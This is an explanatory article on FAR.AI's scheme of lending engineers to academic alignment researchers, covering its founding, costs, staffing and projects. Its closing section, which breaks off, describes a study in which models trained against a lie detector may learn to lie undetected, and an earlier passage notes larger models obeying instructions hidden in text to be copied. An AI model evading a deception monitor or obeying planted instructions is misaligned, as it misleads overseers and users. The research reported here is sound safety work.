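# FAR.AI's model of supplying research engineers to academic AI alignment research

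## The gap between universities and AI companies

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI systems. Four early-career researchers announced it in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR). They intended to hire and train a technical team and lend it to academics and independent researchers who had research plans but too few people to carry them out. FAR.AI now does most of its research itself.

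The launch post lists four leaders of FAR: Ethan Perez, who had recently finished a doctorate at New York University; Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons, doctoral candidates at the University of California, Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral candidate at Columbia University. FAR's website now lists the co-founders as Gleave and Karl Berzins, who does not appear in the launch post. The two already headed the organisation at the time of *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). The organisation's name has also changed. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists an early grant to a "Language Model Safety Fund" led by Perez. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, lists it under the name Fund for Alignment Research and, in a later entry, dates it to October 2021, months before the launch. By December 2022 the name was FAR AI, as in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, and it is now FAR.AI.

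Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an August 2022 survey of the field by Thomas and Eli, describes an experiment from David Krueger's lab at the University of Cambridge that shows how this can fail. The researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the top right corner, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended.

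A study like that usually belongs to a research agenda, a line of work on one question or method spanning several papers. The research lead sets the question and direction. Research engineers build and run the software and experiments, often as co-authors.

### Who did alignment research in 2022

Alignment research had not always needed many engineers. Andy Jones of Anthropic, a company that trains large language models, described why that had changed in *AI safety needs great engineers*, a post from November 2021. In 2020 OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3, which was capable enough that it might already have some of the problems people feared in much stronger systems. Researchers who could previously only predict what might go wrong could now run experiments. But the experiments needed custom software, from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines per project, and few people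 in the field had learned to handle code on that scale. Jones wrote that a shortage of engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work. The post was meant to recruit engineers, so it may overstate the shortage. But if a well-funded company struggled to find them, a doctoral student with no budget for staff is unlikely to have done better.

The later of two head-counts from August and September 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, puts the number of full-time technical researchers at 277, with a range of 99 to 558.

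| Group | Thomas and Eli | *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 35 technical staff | 15 |
| OpenAI | 30 alignment researchers | 20 |
| DeepMind | 20–25 on alignment teams | 20 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | about 20 | 25 |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group, UC Berkeley | 9 | 8 |
| David Krueger's lab, Cambridge | 7 | 7 |
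| FAR | 4 leaders, perhaps 5 engineers | 10 |
| Alignment Research Center | 3 | 2 |
| People outside any listed group | no count | 80 |

The figures are rough and don't always measure the same thing (Thomas and Eli's number for Anthropic includes its whole technical staff). The largest entry in the table is the 80 independent researchers, students, and training programme participants who are outside any listed group.

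Head-counts also understate the gap between universities and frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, the companies that train the most capable models. DeepMind's alignment researchers worked in a company of more than a thousand people, and OpenAI's worked beside about a hundred colleagues who were making models more capable. Colleagues at these companies had already written the training code and got the computing cluster to run, while a professor had only students to help with this work.

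The gap in computing power is even wider, though the best figures are from after 2022. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. That same year, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any major US university it tracks.

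Gleave has attributed the difference to how universities work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (December 2025), Celia Ford observes that training a frontier model takes more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars in computing and a dedicated team of expensive engineers. Gleave told her, "Computer science in academia is not structured to support that." (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists among FAR's principal supporters.) Gleave's remark is surely true, but it concerns training frontier models, which a university could not do even with a few borrowed engineers. In 2022 FAR set out to fill a much smaller gap, between one student with a good question and a team of four or five with working code.

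Ford writes mainly about what the field loses when research leaves universities. Conferences take months to review a paper, so safety researchers post their findings online and get comments from people who mostly know one another already. This is faster, but they lose outside scrutiny. Researchers in natural language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) ignore the established venues and rediscover existing methods. A former OpenAI employee said that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people were willing to start. Universities pay badly, with an average doctoral stipend of roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary, but they leave people free to choose their questions. Lending engineers to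 academics therefore lets research leads get help while keeping the freedom and reviewers they have at a university, an advantage FAR's founders did not claim in 2022.

### Two different arguments for FAR

FAR's founders gave two reasons for this model in their July 2022 launch post. Many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to employ them and no pipeline for finding them. Many talented people also wanted to work on AI safety but lacked a stepping stone into the field. FAR would hire these people to work for the researchers. This plan could succeed without any research agenda becoming large, as long as it produced some useful papers and well-trained engineers.

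A month later Gleave, then on FAR's board, made a more ambitious case in a comment on Thomas and Eli's survey, and they copied the comment into their text. He wrote that FAR's purpose was to "incubate new, scalable alignment research agendas." Incubation here means trying out many early agendas and putting more staff and money into the promising ones.

On this account, a few agendas get large teams, chiefly interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. Many other, very diverse agendas have only one to three people each. Gleave believed that these smaller agendas included many valuable ideas that could grow, but that they stayed small because they lacked institutional support, since the major organisations sensibly concentrate on their own agendas. A shared technical team could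 provide that support and find out which agendas worked, and FAR would then "double down" on those.

On this argument, FAR would have to choose its projects well and at least one would have to grow into a larger effort, because a stream of decent small papers would not be enough.

### Is the tail worth growing?

Gleave's picture fits 2022 fairly well. The survey includes one approach that was a single person's summer project and another with about two full-time researchers. Even the larger academic groups often pursued a collection of small agendas. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, had about 20 people spread over many independent approaches. But there were more mid-sized organizations than Gleave allowed for, such as the nonprofit Ought, which had ten employees and its own method. Thomas and Eli also warn that they knew little of the academic work, so there may have been more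 small projects than they were aware of.

It is harder to tell whether the tail held much of value, and nobody had measured it. The best reason to think it did is that, if no existing approach looks likely to solve the problem, ten unrelated attempts are a better bet than ten more people on the same approach. Thomas and Eli were both enthusiastic about Refine, another incubator of that time, for this reason. Eli was less enthusiastic about FAR, saying that new scalable agendas seemed "great to me in theory" but that the usefulness of FAR's actual projects was hard to judge.

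An agenda's small size could also be evidence against it, since well-informed people may have looked at it and passed. Some funders seem to have leaned this way. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report from the training programme MATS, describes a preference for relatively few promising directions over many speculative new ones. But small size is very little evidence against an agenda if the large organisations passed because they were busy or the idea did nothing for their products, rather than because they judged it weak. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* offers some support for the commercial explanation. It reports that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' research priorities, and that work on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. FAR later made lack of commercial interest part of its selection rule, and by the end of 2023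 it was looking for agendas too large for individual academics and, in the words of *What's New at FAR.AI*, "not aligned with the interests of for-profit organizations."

### What kept small projects small?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that these projects lacked institutional support, specifically engineers. A project with one researcher could also lack several other things.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls unequal access to computing power a main driver of the divide in AI research and development. An engineer without GPUs can't do much for a project that has to train large models. But more computing power does not reliably lead to better research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found no consistent relation between the number of GPUs researchers had and the number of papers they produced, though it found a clearer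 relation with total processing speed, particularly in industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences.

The study of foundation models (large general-purpose models) also found that the median project had four actual contributors and took about four months. By that measure, a lone researcher in Gleave's tail was three people short and a team of three was one short. A small pool of engineers like FAR's can plausibly fill gaps of that size.

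FAR came to treat computing as part of the problem. In the October 2023 podcast *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*, Pour lists a shared cluster for safety researchers among the ideas Gleave mentioned. By that December, FAR had its own cluster, which partner organisations could use.

No outside team could have supplied access to models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on state-of-the-art systems. Some company employees, however, report having little more access than academics do. Extra engineers are close to useless for an agenda that depends on the inner workings of a closed model, but they help far more when the system is open to study. One of FAR's first projects was an attack on KataGo, a Go-playing program that anyone can download.

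The strongest evidence against the engineering diagnosis, though recent, points to a shortage of mentors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce. Each can take on only so many juniors before quality suffers, so organisations with money to spend still turn good candidates away. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from April 2026, reaches the same conclusion, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck. The three findings are not independent, because the review relies heavily on the MATS interviews and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, was reporting a conversation with MATS's co-director.

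Universities may not be able to supply the missing mentors. In an older debate under the post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, academia's supply of senior researchers counted as one of its big advantages, but a commenter replied that these researchers would not necessarily have anything useful to say about safety.

If supervision is the real limit, the two needs described in the launch post are hard to meet together, because newcomers who need a stepping stone also need someone to teach them, and a researcher who is short of collaborators is probably short of time to teach. FAR's answer was to manage and train the engineers itself, but that supervision still takes someone's time. Stepping stones are no longer so rare, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes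 accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

People inside the labs do not feel short of ideas. Rohin Shah, who leads the alignment team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the team knows what it needs to do and that the hard part is implementation. Shah meant getting a safety feature into Gemini, the company's main model, without breaking any of a hundred other requirements. A doctoral student with an untested method has a different problem, so Shah's remark doesn't directly support FAR's model. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect ideas to become the scarcer input as AI agents take over the coding. They foresee less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for people who can start new lines of research.

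The diagnosis that academic researchers lacked engineering support was reasonable in 2022, at least for projects that could run on modest hardware and open models. It looks weaker each year as coding agents improve.

### Can a shared team also pick the winners?

In Gleave's last step, the technical team has to both help and judge. Jones's account of Anthropic casts some doubt on whether it can do even the first. *AI safety needs great engineers* describes labs where the distinction between researcher and engineer was disappearing, because even the first prototype took serious engineering. It no longer worked well for researchers to think of something and hand it to engineers to clean up. A lending service could easily recreate that division between two organisations. To avoid this, the engineers would have to join at the start and stay long enough to shape the question.

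Judging research is harder still. Engineers who build an experiment learn whether the method works, along with details a grant reviewer never sees, such as how fragile the result is and how much tuning it took. But judging whether the method matters for alignment takes what MATS Research calls research taste, perhaps the most essential and elusive skill in the field. FAR's senior people would have to supply it, and in 2022 most of them were still doctoral students.

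Gleave also cited a "fair amount of demand" for the service as an early sign that it met a real need. This is weak evidence, because FAR was not charging its partners at the time and most of the agendas it supported belonged to its own four leaders. Gleave presented the model as open to revision, and said FAR might bring some or all of the research leads in-house in the long term.

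## How the shared engineering team worked

In 2022, a researcher who wanted FAR's help needed little more than an agenda. FAR would recruit and train engineers, then manage them while they worked on the researcher's project. The founders called this "a technical team as a service" in their launch post, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're Hiring!)*. If requests exceeded the team's capacity, FAR would rank them by how promising it considered each agenda.

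Partners paid nothing at first because FAR covered the cost from its general funding. FAR planned to charge heavy users at cost later. Partners could pay from an existing grant, or FAR would help raise the money.

The first engineers were to write reliable reference versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback, train language models on written feedback, and look for weaknesses in game-playing programs stronger than any human. FAR was also hiring freelance communicators to help with writing, graphics and presentations, and promised them co-authorship or an acknowledgement. It made no such promise to engineers in the launch post, but offered them authorship in later advertisements. Authorship matters to people trying to get into research because they need papers to show their next employer.

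### The first users

FAR's four core partners were its own leaders: Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi. It was also trying out collaborations with the labs of David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt. A job advertisement from that time, *Operations Manager*, also lists several individual researchers in universities and industry as collaborators. FAR had chosen partners with different agendas and needs to test the model in a range of situations, and it hoped to add more partners within three to six months. It had the equivalent of six full-time staff at the time.

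This was a reasonable way to test whether a small team could be useful on very different projects, but a poor test of the service. None of the leaders had to persuade a sceptical stranger that their agenda deserved help, or worry that FAR would move an engineer elsewhere. Once many outsiders applied, the same four people would have had to rank those requests against their own.

The trials with the two labs were therefore the more informative part, but FAR does not seem to have published any account of how they went. Two papers might have come from them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to read a language model's provisional guess at the next word from each of its layers. Two of its eight authors list FAR as an affiliation, and Steinhardt is the last author. But both of those authors also list another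 institution, and the acknowledgements mention no loan of engineers. *Training Equilibria in Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Krueger and Gleave, 2022) is a theoretical workshop paper. It has only three authors, one of them a leader of FAR, so it looks more like researchers writing together than a lab borrowing staff.

There is also no sign that FAR ever billed a partner. But funders did support one research lead, Perez, through FAR. After a first grant in October 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended another $463,693 over 18 months for projects he led. Good Ventures also lists a $645,750 grant to FAR for projects by independent researchers whom Perez would mentor. The three grants total about $1.5 million. This arrangement resembles the version of the plan in which FAR helps a partner raise money, but Perez was a co-founder whom the funder had backed before FAR's launch, and a doctoral student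 with an untried idea could not have counted on the same support.

### How FAR differed from BERI

Academics could already get help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had worked with university research groups since 2017. FAR expected to support many of the same people. In the launch post, its founders wrote that FAR differed from BERI in providing a technical team rather than operational support, working with individuals rather than mainly with whole labs, and being "more opinionated" about whom to help.

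The first difference is smaller than it sounds. In a 2017 funding proposal, BERI offered plenty of operational help, including event planning, web development and typesetting, but it also wanted to hire a machine learning engineer for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The engineer would reproduce published results, turn theoretical algorithms into working code and prepare the center's software for release. BERI noted that such work looks good to employers in industry but does little for a young academic's career, since academics advance by publishing.

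Years before FAR existed, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire research engineers for CHAI, after professors and students convinced it that the center "could make more progress with more engineering support." A later Open Philanthropy grant of $705,000 included a year's funding for machine learning researchers BERI hired. One BERI engineer, Austin Hoag, had a doctorate in physics and developed open-source safety and fairness software there before moving to industry, according to Sony AI's *Austin Hoag*.

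So FAR did not invent the practice of lending engineers to alignment academics. What it added was a standing team. BERI's partners usually came with a gap they had already identified, and BERI found a person to fill it, normally starting with a two-month trial on something small. FAR would choose and train people before a particular partner needed them, and manage them afterwards. That is worth a lot to a research lead who has never hired a programmer, and rather less to a professor who knows exactly whom to hire and only needs someone to run the payroll. (From a distance the two were easy to mix up. EA Forum's *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)*, an entry from July 2022, describes FAR as helping researchers "by hiring contractors", which would do equally well for BERI.)

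The founders expected the line between labs and individuals to blur, and it did. FAR was trying out work with two labs from the start. A year later, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023) invited individual academics as well as research groups to apply to BERI. Krueger dealt with both organisations, and Open Philanthropy recommended $140,050 to BERI for its collaboration with him. Dealing with both makes sense if a lab needs equipment and travel from BERI and code from FAR.

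BERI wasn't neutral, since its executive director vetted every task for its likely impact and for whether someone else would do it anyway. But FAR proposed to judge whole research agendas. Deciding that one colleague's approach to alignment is more promising than another's is much harder than deciding that a lab needs a better website.

BERI also has better evidence than FAR that its help mattered. In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people at its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more of their own effort. These estimates are generous, since the respondents were getting a free service, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. Still, BERI was right to ask what would have happened without its help, and FAR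 does not appear to have published an equivalent survey of its partners.

### What an engineer cost

FAR's launch post offered engineers $50 to $100 an hour on renewable contracts of 6 to 12 months. A full-time engineer works 1,040 hours in six months, so a six-month contract cost $52,000 to $104,000 and a 12-month contract cost $104,000 to $208,000.

For the October 2021 grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment, and Perez planned to hire and supervise four engineers, which works out to $106,450 each. At $50 an hour, that would pay an engineer for one year and leave about $2,450 for equipment. At $75 an hour it would last about eight months, and at $100 a little more than six. FAR advertised these rates nine months after the grant, so Perez may have paid something different. A grant of that size could plausibly fund a first project for each engineer, but it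 could not sustain a research agenda over several papers.

These figures also leave out recruitment, training and management, which were supposed to make FAR more than a list of freelancers. Suppose a supervisor who costs $100 an hour spends one hour for every five that an engineer works. That adds $20 to each of the engineer's hours, or $41,600 over a full-time year. The total rises by 20% for an engineer on $100 an hour and by 40% for one on $50, who is probably more junior and needs more supervision. FAR described many of its staff as junior. It may have been a good place for them to learn, but their low hourly rates make the service look cheaper than it was.

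Charging professors for engineers' time would have been difficult. BERI's entire $140,050 grant for the Krueger collaboration would have paid for between 35 and 70 weeks of one engineer, not counting supervision. A professor could hardly have found that much in an ordinary budget, so in practice charging "at cost" meant that somebody would have to win a new grant.

### From contractor to member of technical staff

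Everyone FAR took on in 2022 was a contractor. FAR could not hire anyone directly because it operated under fiscal sponsorship, with an existing charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, holding its money and legal status. Short contracts were therefore partly a legal necessity, and they do not prove that the founders thought engineers should stay only briefly.

By about 2024 FAR was an independent nonprofit and could employ people. In *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, it offered engineers a salary, and visa sponsorship for those working in person. Engineers would still work regularly with outside academic labs and could move between research agendas over time.

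| | 2022 | About 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | contractor for 6–12 months, renewable | employee | employee, usually in a research pod |
| Full-time pay for a year | $104,000–$208,000 at the hourly rates | $80,000–$175,000 | $100,000–$190,000 |
| Programming test | not specified in the launch post | 90 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Paid work trial | not specified in the launch post | 1–2 weeks | up to 1 week |

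The pay range for engineers barely changed between 2022 and 2026, although the table seems to show a cut. Contractors earn nothing while they are on holiday, so one who took five weeks off in 2022 would have made between $94,000 and $188,000, almost exactly the 2026 range. Employees also have the security of benefits. The 2026 advertisement *Research Engineer* lists 25 days of paid leave, a small pension contribution and 94% of the cost of health insurance for full-time staff in the United States.

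FAR's selection process has stayed fairly constant since about 2024. Candidates take a programming test, have two interviews and then do a paid work trial. The trial is the most useful step for this kind of service, because a strong programmer can still be very bad at running experiments that keep failing for unclear reasons. But it is far shorter than BERI's two months. A week or two can show whether someone writes good code, but it shows little about whether they can work for half a year with a research lead who keeps changing the question.

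Mentoring has become more formal. In 2022 FAR spoke of on-the-job training. By about 2024 engineers were to learn programming style from code reviews and research judgement from project meetings, and by 2026 FAR had added pair programming and regular one-to-one conversations. By then, everyone on a project was also supposed to help with analysis and writing. This partly answers the worry, raised by Andy Jones's account of Anthropic, that lending out engineers would separate the people with ideas from the people who build things.

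By 2026 FAR had nearly given up that separation. Engineers and scientists are both "Members of Technical Staff", and FAR describes significant overlap between the two roles, though scientists are still the ones who take ownership of an agenda. The *Research Scientist* listing advertised $120,000 to $190,000, a higher minimum than for engineers but the same maximum.

Most technical staff now work in research pods, small teams that stay together as their projects change. In *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR planned to grow from three research pods to five, and from 15 technical staff to 30, within 12 to 18 months. The leads of the research pods and of a separate engineering pod answer to the head of engineering for their pods' progress.

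### Where the design strained

Six months is a short time for an engineer who is new to machine learning. An engineer who spent the first two months learning the field and the project's code would have four left, which is about how long a typical paper on large general-purpose models takes. They would then leave, or start again with another lead, just as they had become really useful to the first. Renewal could solve this, but only if FAR had the money and the lead had more work.

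A borrowed engineer also had two bosses. The research lead decided what was worth doing, while FAR controlled the contract and could rank another agenda higher. If an engineer found in month three that a method worked only after heavy tuning, FAR would need to hear this quickly to pick the best agendas. But the lead might well prefer another three months of tuning, and the engineer would want to be on a paper. Such a dispute would have been hard to avoid with outside partners, but there is no public record of one at FAR, and there may never have been one while the leads and managers were mostly the same people.

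FAR encouraged its engineers to develop their own views on AI safety, and by 2026 to propose new research directions. After a year or two, an engineer who takes that advice becomes less willing to spend another year on someone else's idea. This serves the founders' goal of bringing people into the field, even if the engineer leaves. But it also means the lending service must repeatedly train replacements, which takes up senior people's time. By about 2024 FAR was interviewing only exceptional candidates for the engineering job, and said it would grow faster once it had more managers.

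Pods address most of these problems by giving engineers lasting colleagues, one employer, and some say in what they work on next. But a team built to stay together is harder to lend out, and it needs a lead who is there all the time. In an April 2026 advertisement, *Research Lead*, FAR sought such a lead to set an agenda, mentor the technical staff and write some code. The lead could also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers if their work extended the lead's agenda.

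## What became of the projects

When FAR launched in July 2022, its announcement already credited it with a method for training language models on written feedback and a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse. Perez was the senior author on both.

### Training on written feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually chose the better of two answers. Each choice conveys very little information, whereas in a written comment people can explain what is wrong with an answer.

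In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used people's comments to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. A model wrote a summary, a person commented on it, and the model then produced 20 revisions. The researchers kept the revision closest in meaning to each comment and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the ones they kept. With comments on only 100 summaries, evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points. They preferred those of OpenAI's InstructGPT to human-written ones 35% of the time.

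The paper came out in April 2022, before FAR launched, so none of its authors lists FAR as an affiliation. Two of them thank Open Philanthropy for funding and may have been among the engineers Perez planned to hire with the October 2021 grant. FAR's first result therefore came from the project that FAR grew out of, so it isn't evidence of whether lending engineers to outsiders works.

Four of the seven authors do list FAR as an affiliation on the larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). The researchers spent $40,000 on data and evaluation and collected comments on 5,000 summaries. With 100 comments, the method did worse than the model that had written the first drafts, which it had beaten in 2022. The researchers suspect the comments were the reason. In 2022 they had written the comments themselves and often described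 the summary they wanted, so choosing the revision most similar to the comment worked well. With comments from many hired annotators, this way of choosing worked no better than picking at random.

With all 5,000 comments and a better way of choosing revisions, the model beat human summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained directly on human summaries. The 2022 and 2023 figures aren't directly comparable because the human summaries were also better in 2023. The team reached 50.8% only by adding ordinary comparisons. Their model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs, picked the best. That procedure also beat written feedback on its own, although writing 64 summaries every time takes a lot of computation. These results suggest that written feedback was a useful supplement to the standard method, rather than the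 "data-efficient alternative" described in the launch post.

According to Scheurer and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional AI project used the same method to train a chatbot, but with feedback written by a language model instead of a person. Perez was also an author on that project, and listed Anthropic as an affiliation by 2023.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models are better at predicting text and usually at most other things. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for datasets on which models instead get worse as they grow. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000.

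One winning entry includes a prompt for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to finish with "fonder", because they have learned the proverb more thoroughly. Another entry adds "not" to multiple-choice questions, and many larger models answer as if it weren't there. The organisers also had people check the answers, since entrants could make good models look bad by marking right answers wrong. The checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers in every winning dataset.

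FAR supplied some of the researchers for the prize, including McKenzie, and much of the administration. Open Philanthropy funded it, and Gleave, Berzins and two colleagues helped with funding applications and paid the winners. Anthropic and DeepMind tested the entries on models that outsiders, including FAR's engineers, couldn't use.

The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prizes, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world.

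Some of the trends also failed to hold in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (November 2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, which had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling as models grew on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. Adding a single worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four. Wei and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models are good enough to do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as matching "beagle" with "dog" and missing the "not", and that larger models can do the real task.

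But McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks where performance recovered, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small one. GPT-4 did well on several tasks in 2023 but badly on the proverbs. On one task, models improved with size at first, and then became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text they were only supposed to copy. Although the contest set out to find tasks on which models get worse with scale, its more lasting lesson is that a trend in small models can reverse in either direction.

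Researchers are still studying why larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the question to reasoning length, with tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark, on which larger open models do worse than smaller ones. It reports a very large effect, but this is exaggerated because it was measured only on problems that already showed the pattern.

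### Beating a superhuman Go program

The attack on KataGo was closer to what FAR had advertised. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lists each person's contribution. Michael Dennis at Berkeley had constructed a board position that KataGo handled badly, which inspired the project. Tony Wang of MIT invented the main algorithm, and Gleave managed the work. From FAR, Tom Tseng ran many of the evaluations, Nora Belrose built simpler attacks for comparison, and Joseph Miller made the website. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert at FAR and McGill University, worked out what the attack was doing.

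KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, that played only against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

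The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected version of KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
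| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

A visit is one step of looking ahead. The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing fix, and the last two are for KataGo without it. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and with 10 million it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but it doesn't make KataGo safe from the attack.

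The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo because it has learned to exploit one weakness. Pelrine learned the technique from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

These results are strong evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of AI, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

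KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network searching 32 visits per move won all 50 of its games against the old adversary. The researchers then extended the adversary's training by about half, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

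A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested three kinds of defence. Go should be a favourable case, because the programs already play far better than people and making them harder to exploit need not make them worse at ordinary play. One defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. Another withstood the original attack, but the researchers retrained the adversary to beat it with 8% of the computing that the defence had used, and the adversary's strategy again barely changed.

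By December 2023 FAR had widened this work into a "science of robustness", as *What's New at FAR.AI* calls it. The work now also covered language models, and questions such as whether larger models are harder to attack and whether future superhuman systems will still have such weaknesses.

### Codebook features

The clearest example of FAR lending an engineer to an outside research lead is *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), a paper on interpretability. Its contributions note lists Alex Tamkin, then at Stanford University, as the main research contributor, FAR's Mohammad Taufeeque as the main engineering contributor, and Stanford's Noah Goodman as an adviser. An Open Philanthropy fellowship supported Tamkin, and another organisation, Hofvarpnir Studios, provided the computing, so FAR's main contribution was Taufeeque's time.

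Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, which is very hard to interpret because any one number may play a part in many unrelated ideas. Tamkin and colleagues gave a layer a fixed codebook of, typically, 10,000 lists of numbers, called codes. For each list *a* that the layer produces, the method finds the *k* codes *c* that point in the most similar direction, measured by *a·c* / (|*a*||*c*|), and passes on the sum of those codes in place of *a*. The researchers then trained the model further to work with this restriction. Eight codes carry at most 91 bits of information, compared with 16,384 bits for a typical list of 1,024 numbers.

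The researchers first tested the method on sequences from a simple machine with 100 known states. Individual codes picked out individual states with 97.1% precision, while the best single neurons averaged 70.5%. When they swapped in the code for a different state, the model's predictions changed as if the machine were in that state. This shows that the model uses the codes, which a correlation alone could not show.

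In a language model with 410 million parameters, the researchers found codes for topics such as football. Switching on the football codes raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. But the restriction lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fragment from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The researchers call this loss modest, but few companies would accept it in a product.

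This work needed only one to four GPUs at a time, so one good engineer could speed it up considerably. But FAR was unlikely to keep the project. By the time the paper appeared, Tamkin was at Anthropic and was a co-author of its 2023 study of a rival method, dictionary learning. Dictionary learning usually uses a sparse autoencoder to look for readable features in a finished model, without retraining the model around a codebook. FAR's researchers also tried sparse autoencoders when they wanted readable features for their work on deception in 2025.

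### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, by Cundy and Gleave (2025), who were both at FAR, starts from the problem that checking whether a model's answers are true is expensive, and cheap reviewers may prefer a pleasant lie. A company might be tempted to train a lie detector on the model's internal activity and send only suspicious answers to expensive reviewers. But training on the results might teach the model to fool the detector.

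Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a true and a false answer. In one question, a finance chief asks an entertainment app whether anything unusual has happened. According to its log, the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the false answer is that there were no problems. Cundy and Gleave trained the lie detector on 5% of the data. They then simulated reviewers who gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1, so the highest-scoring strategy was to lie without being detected.

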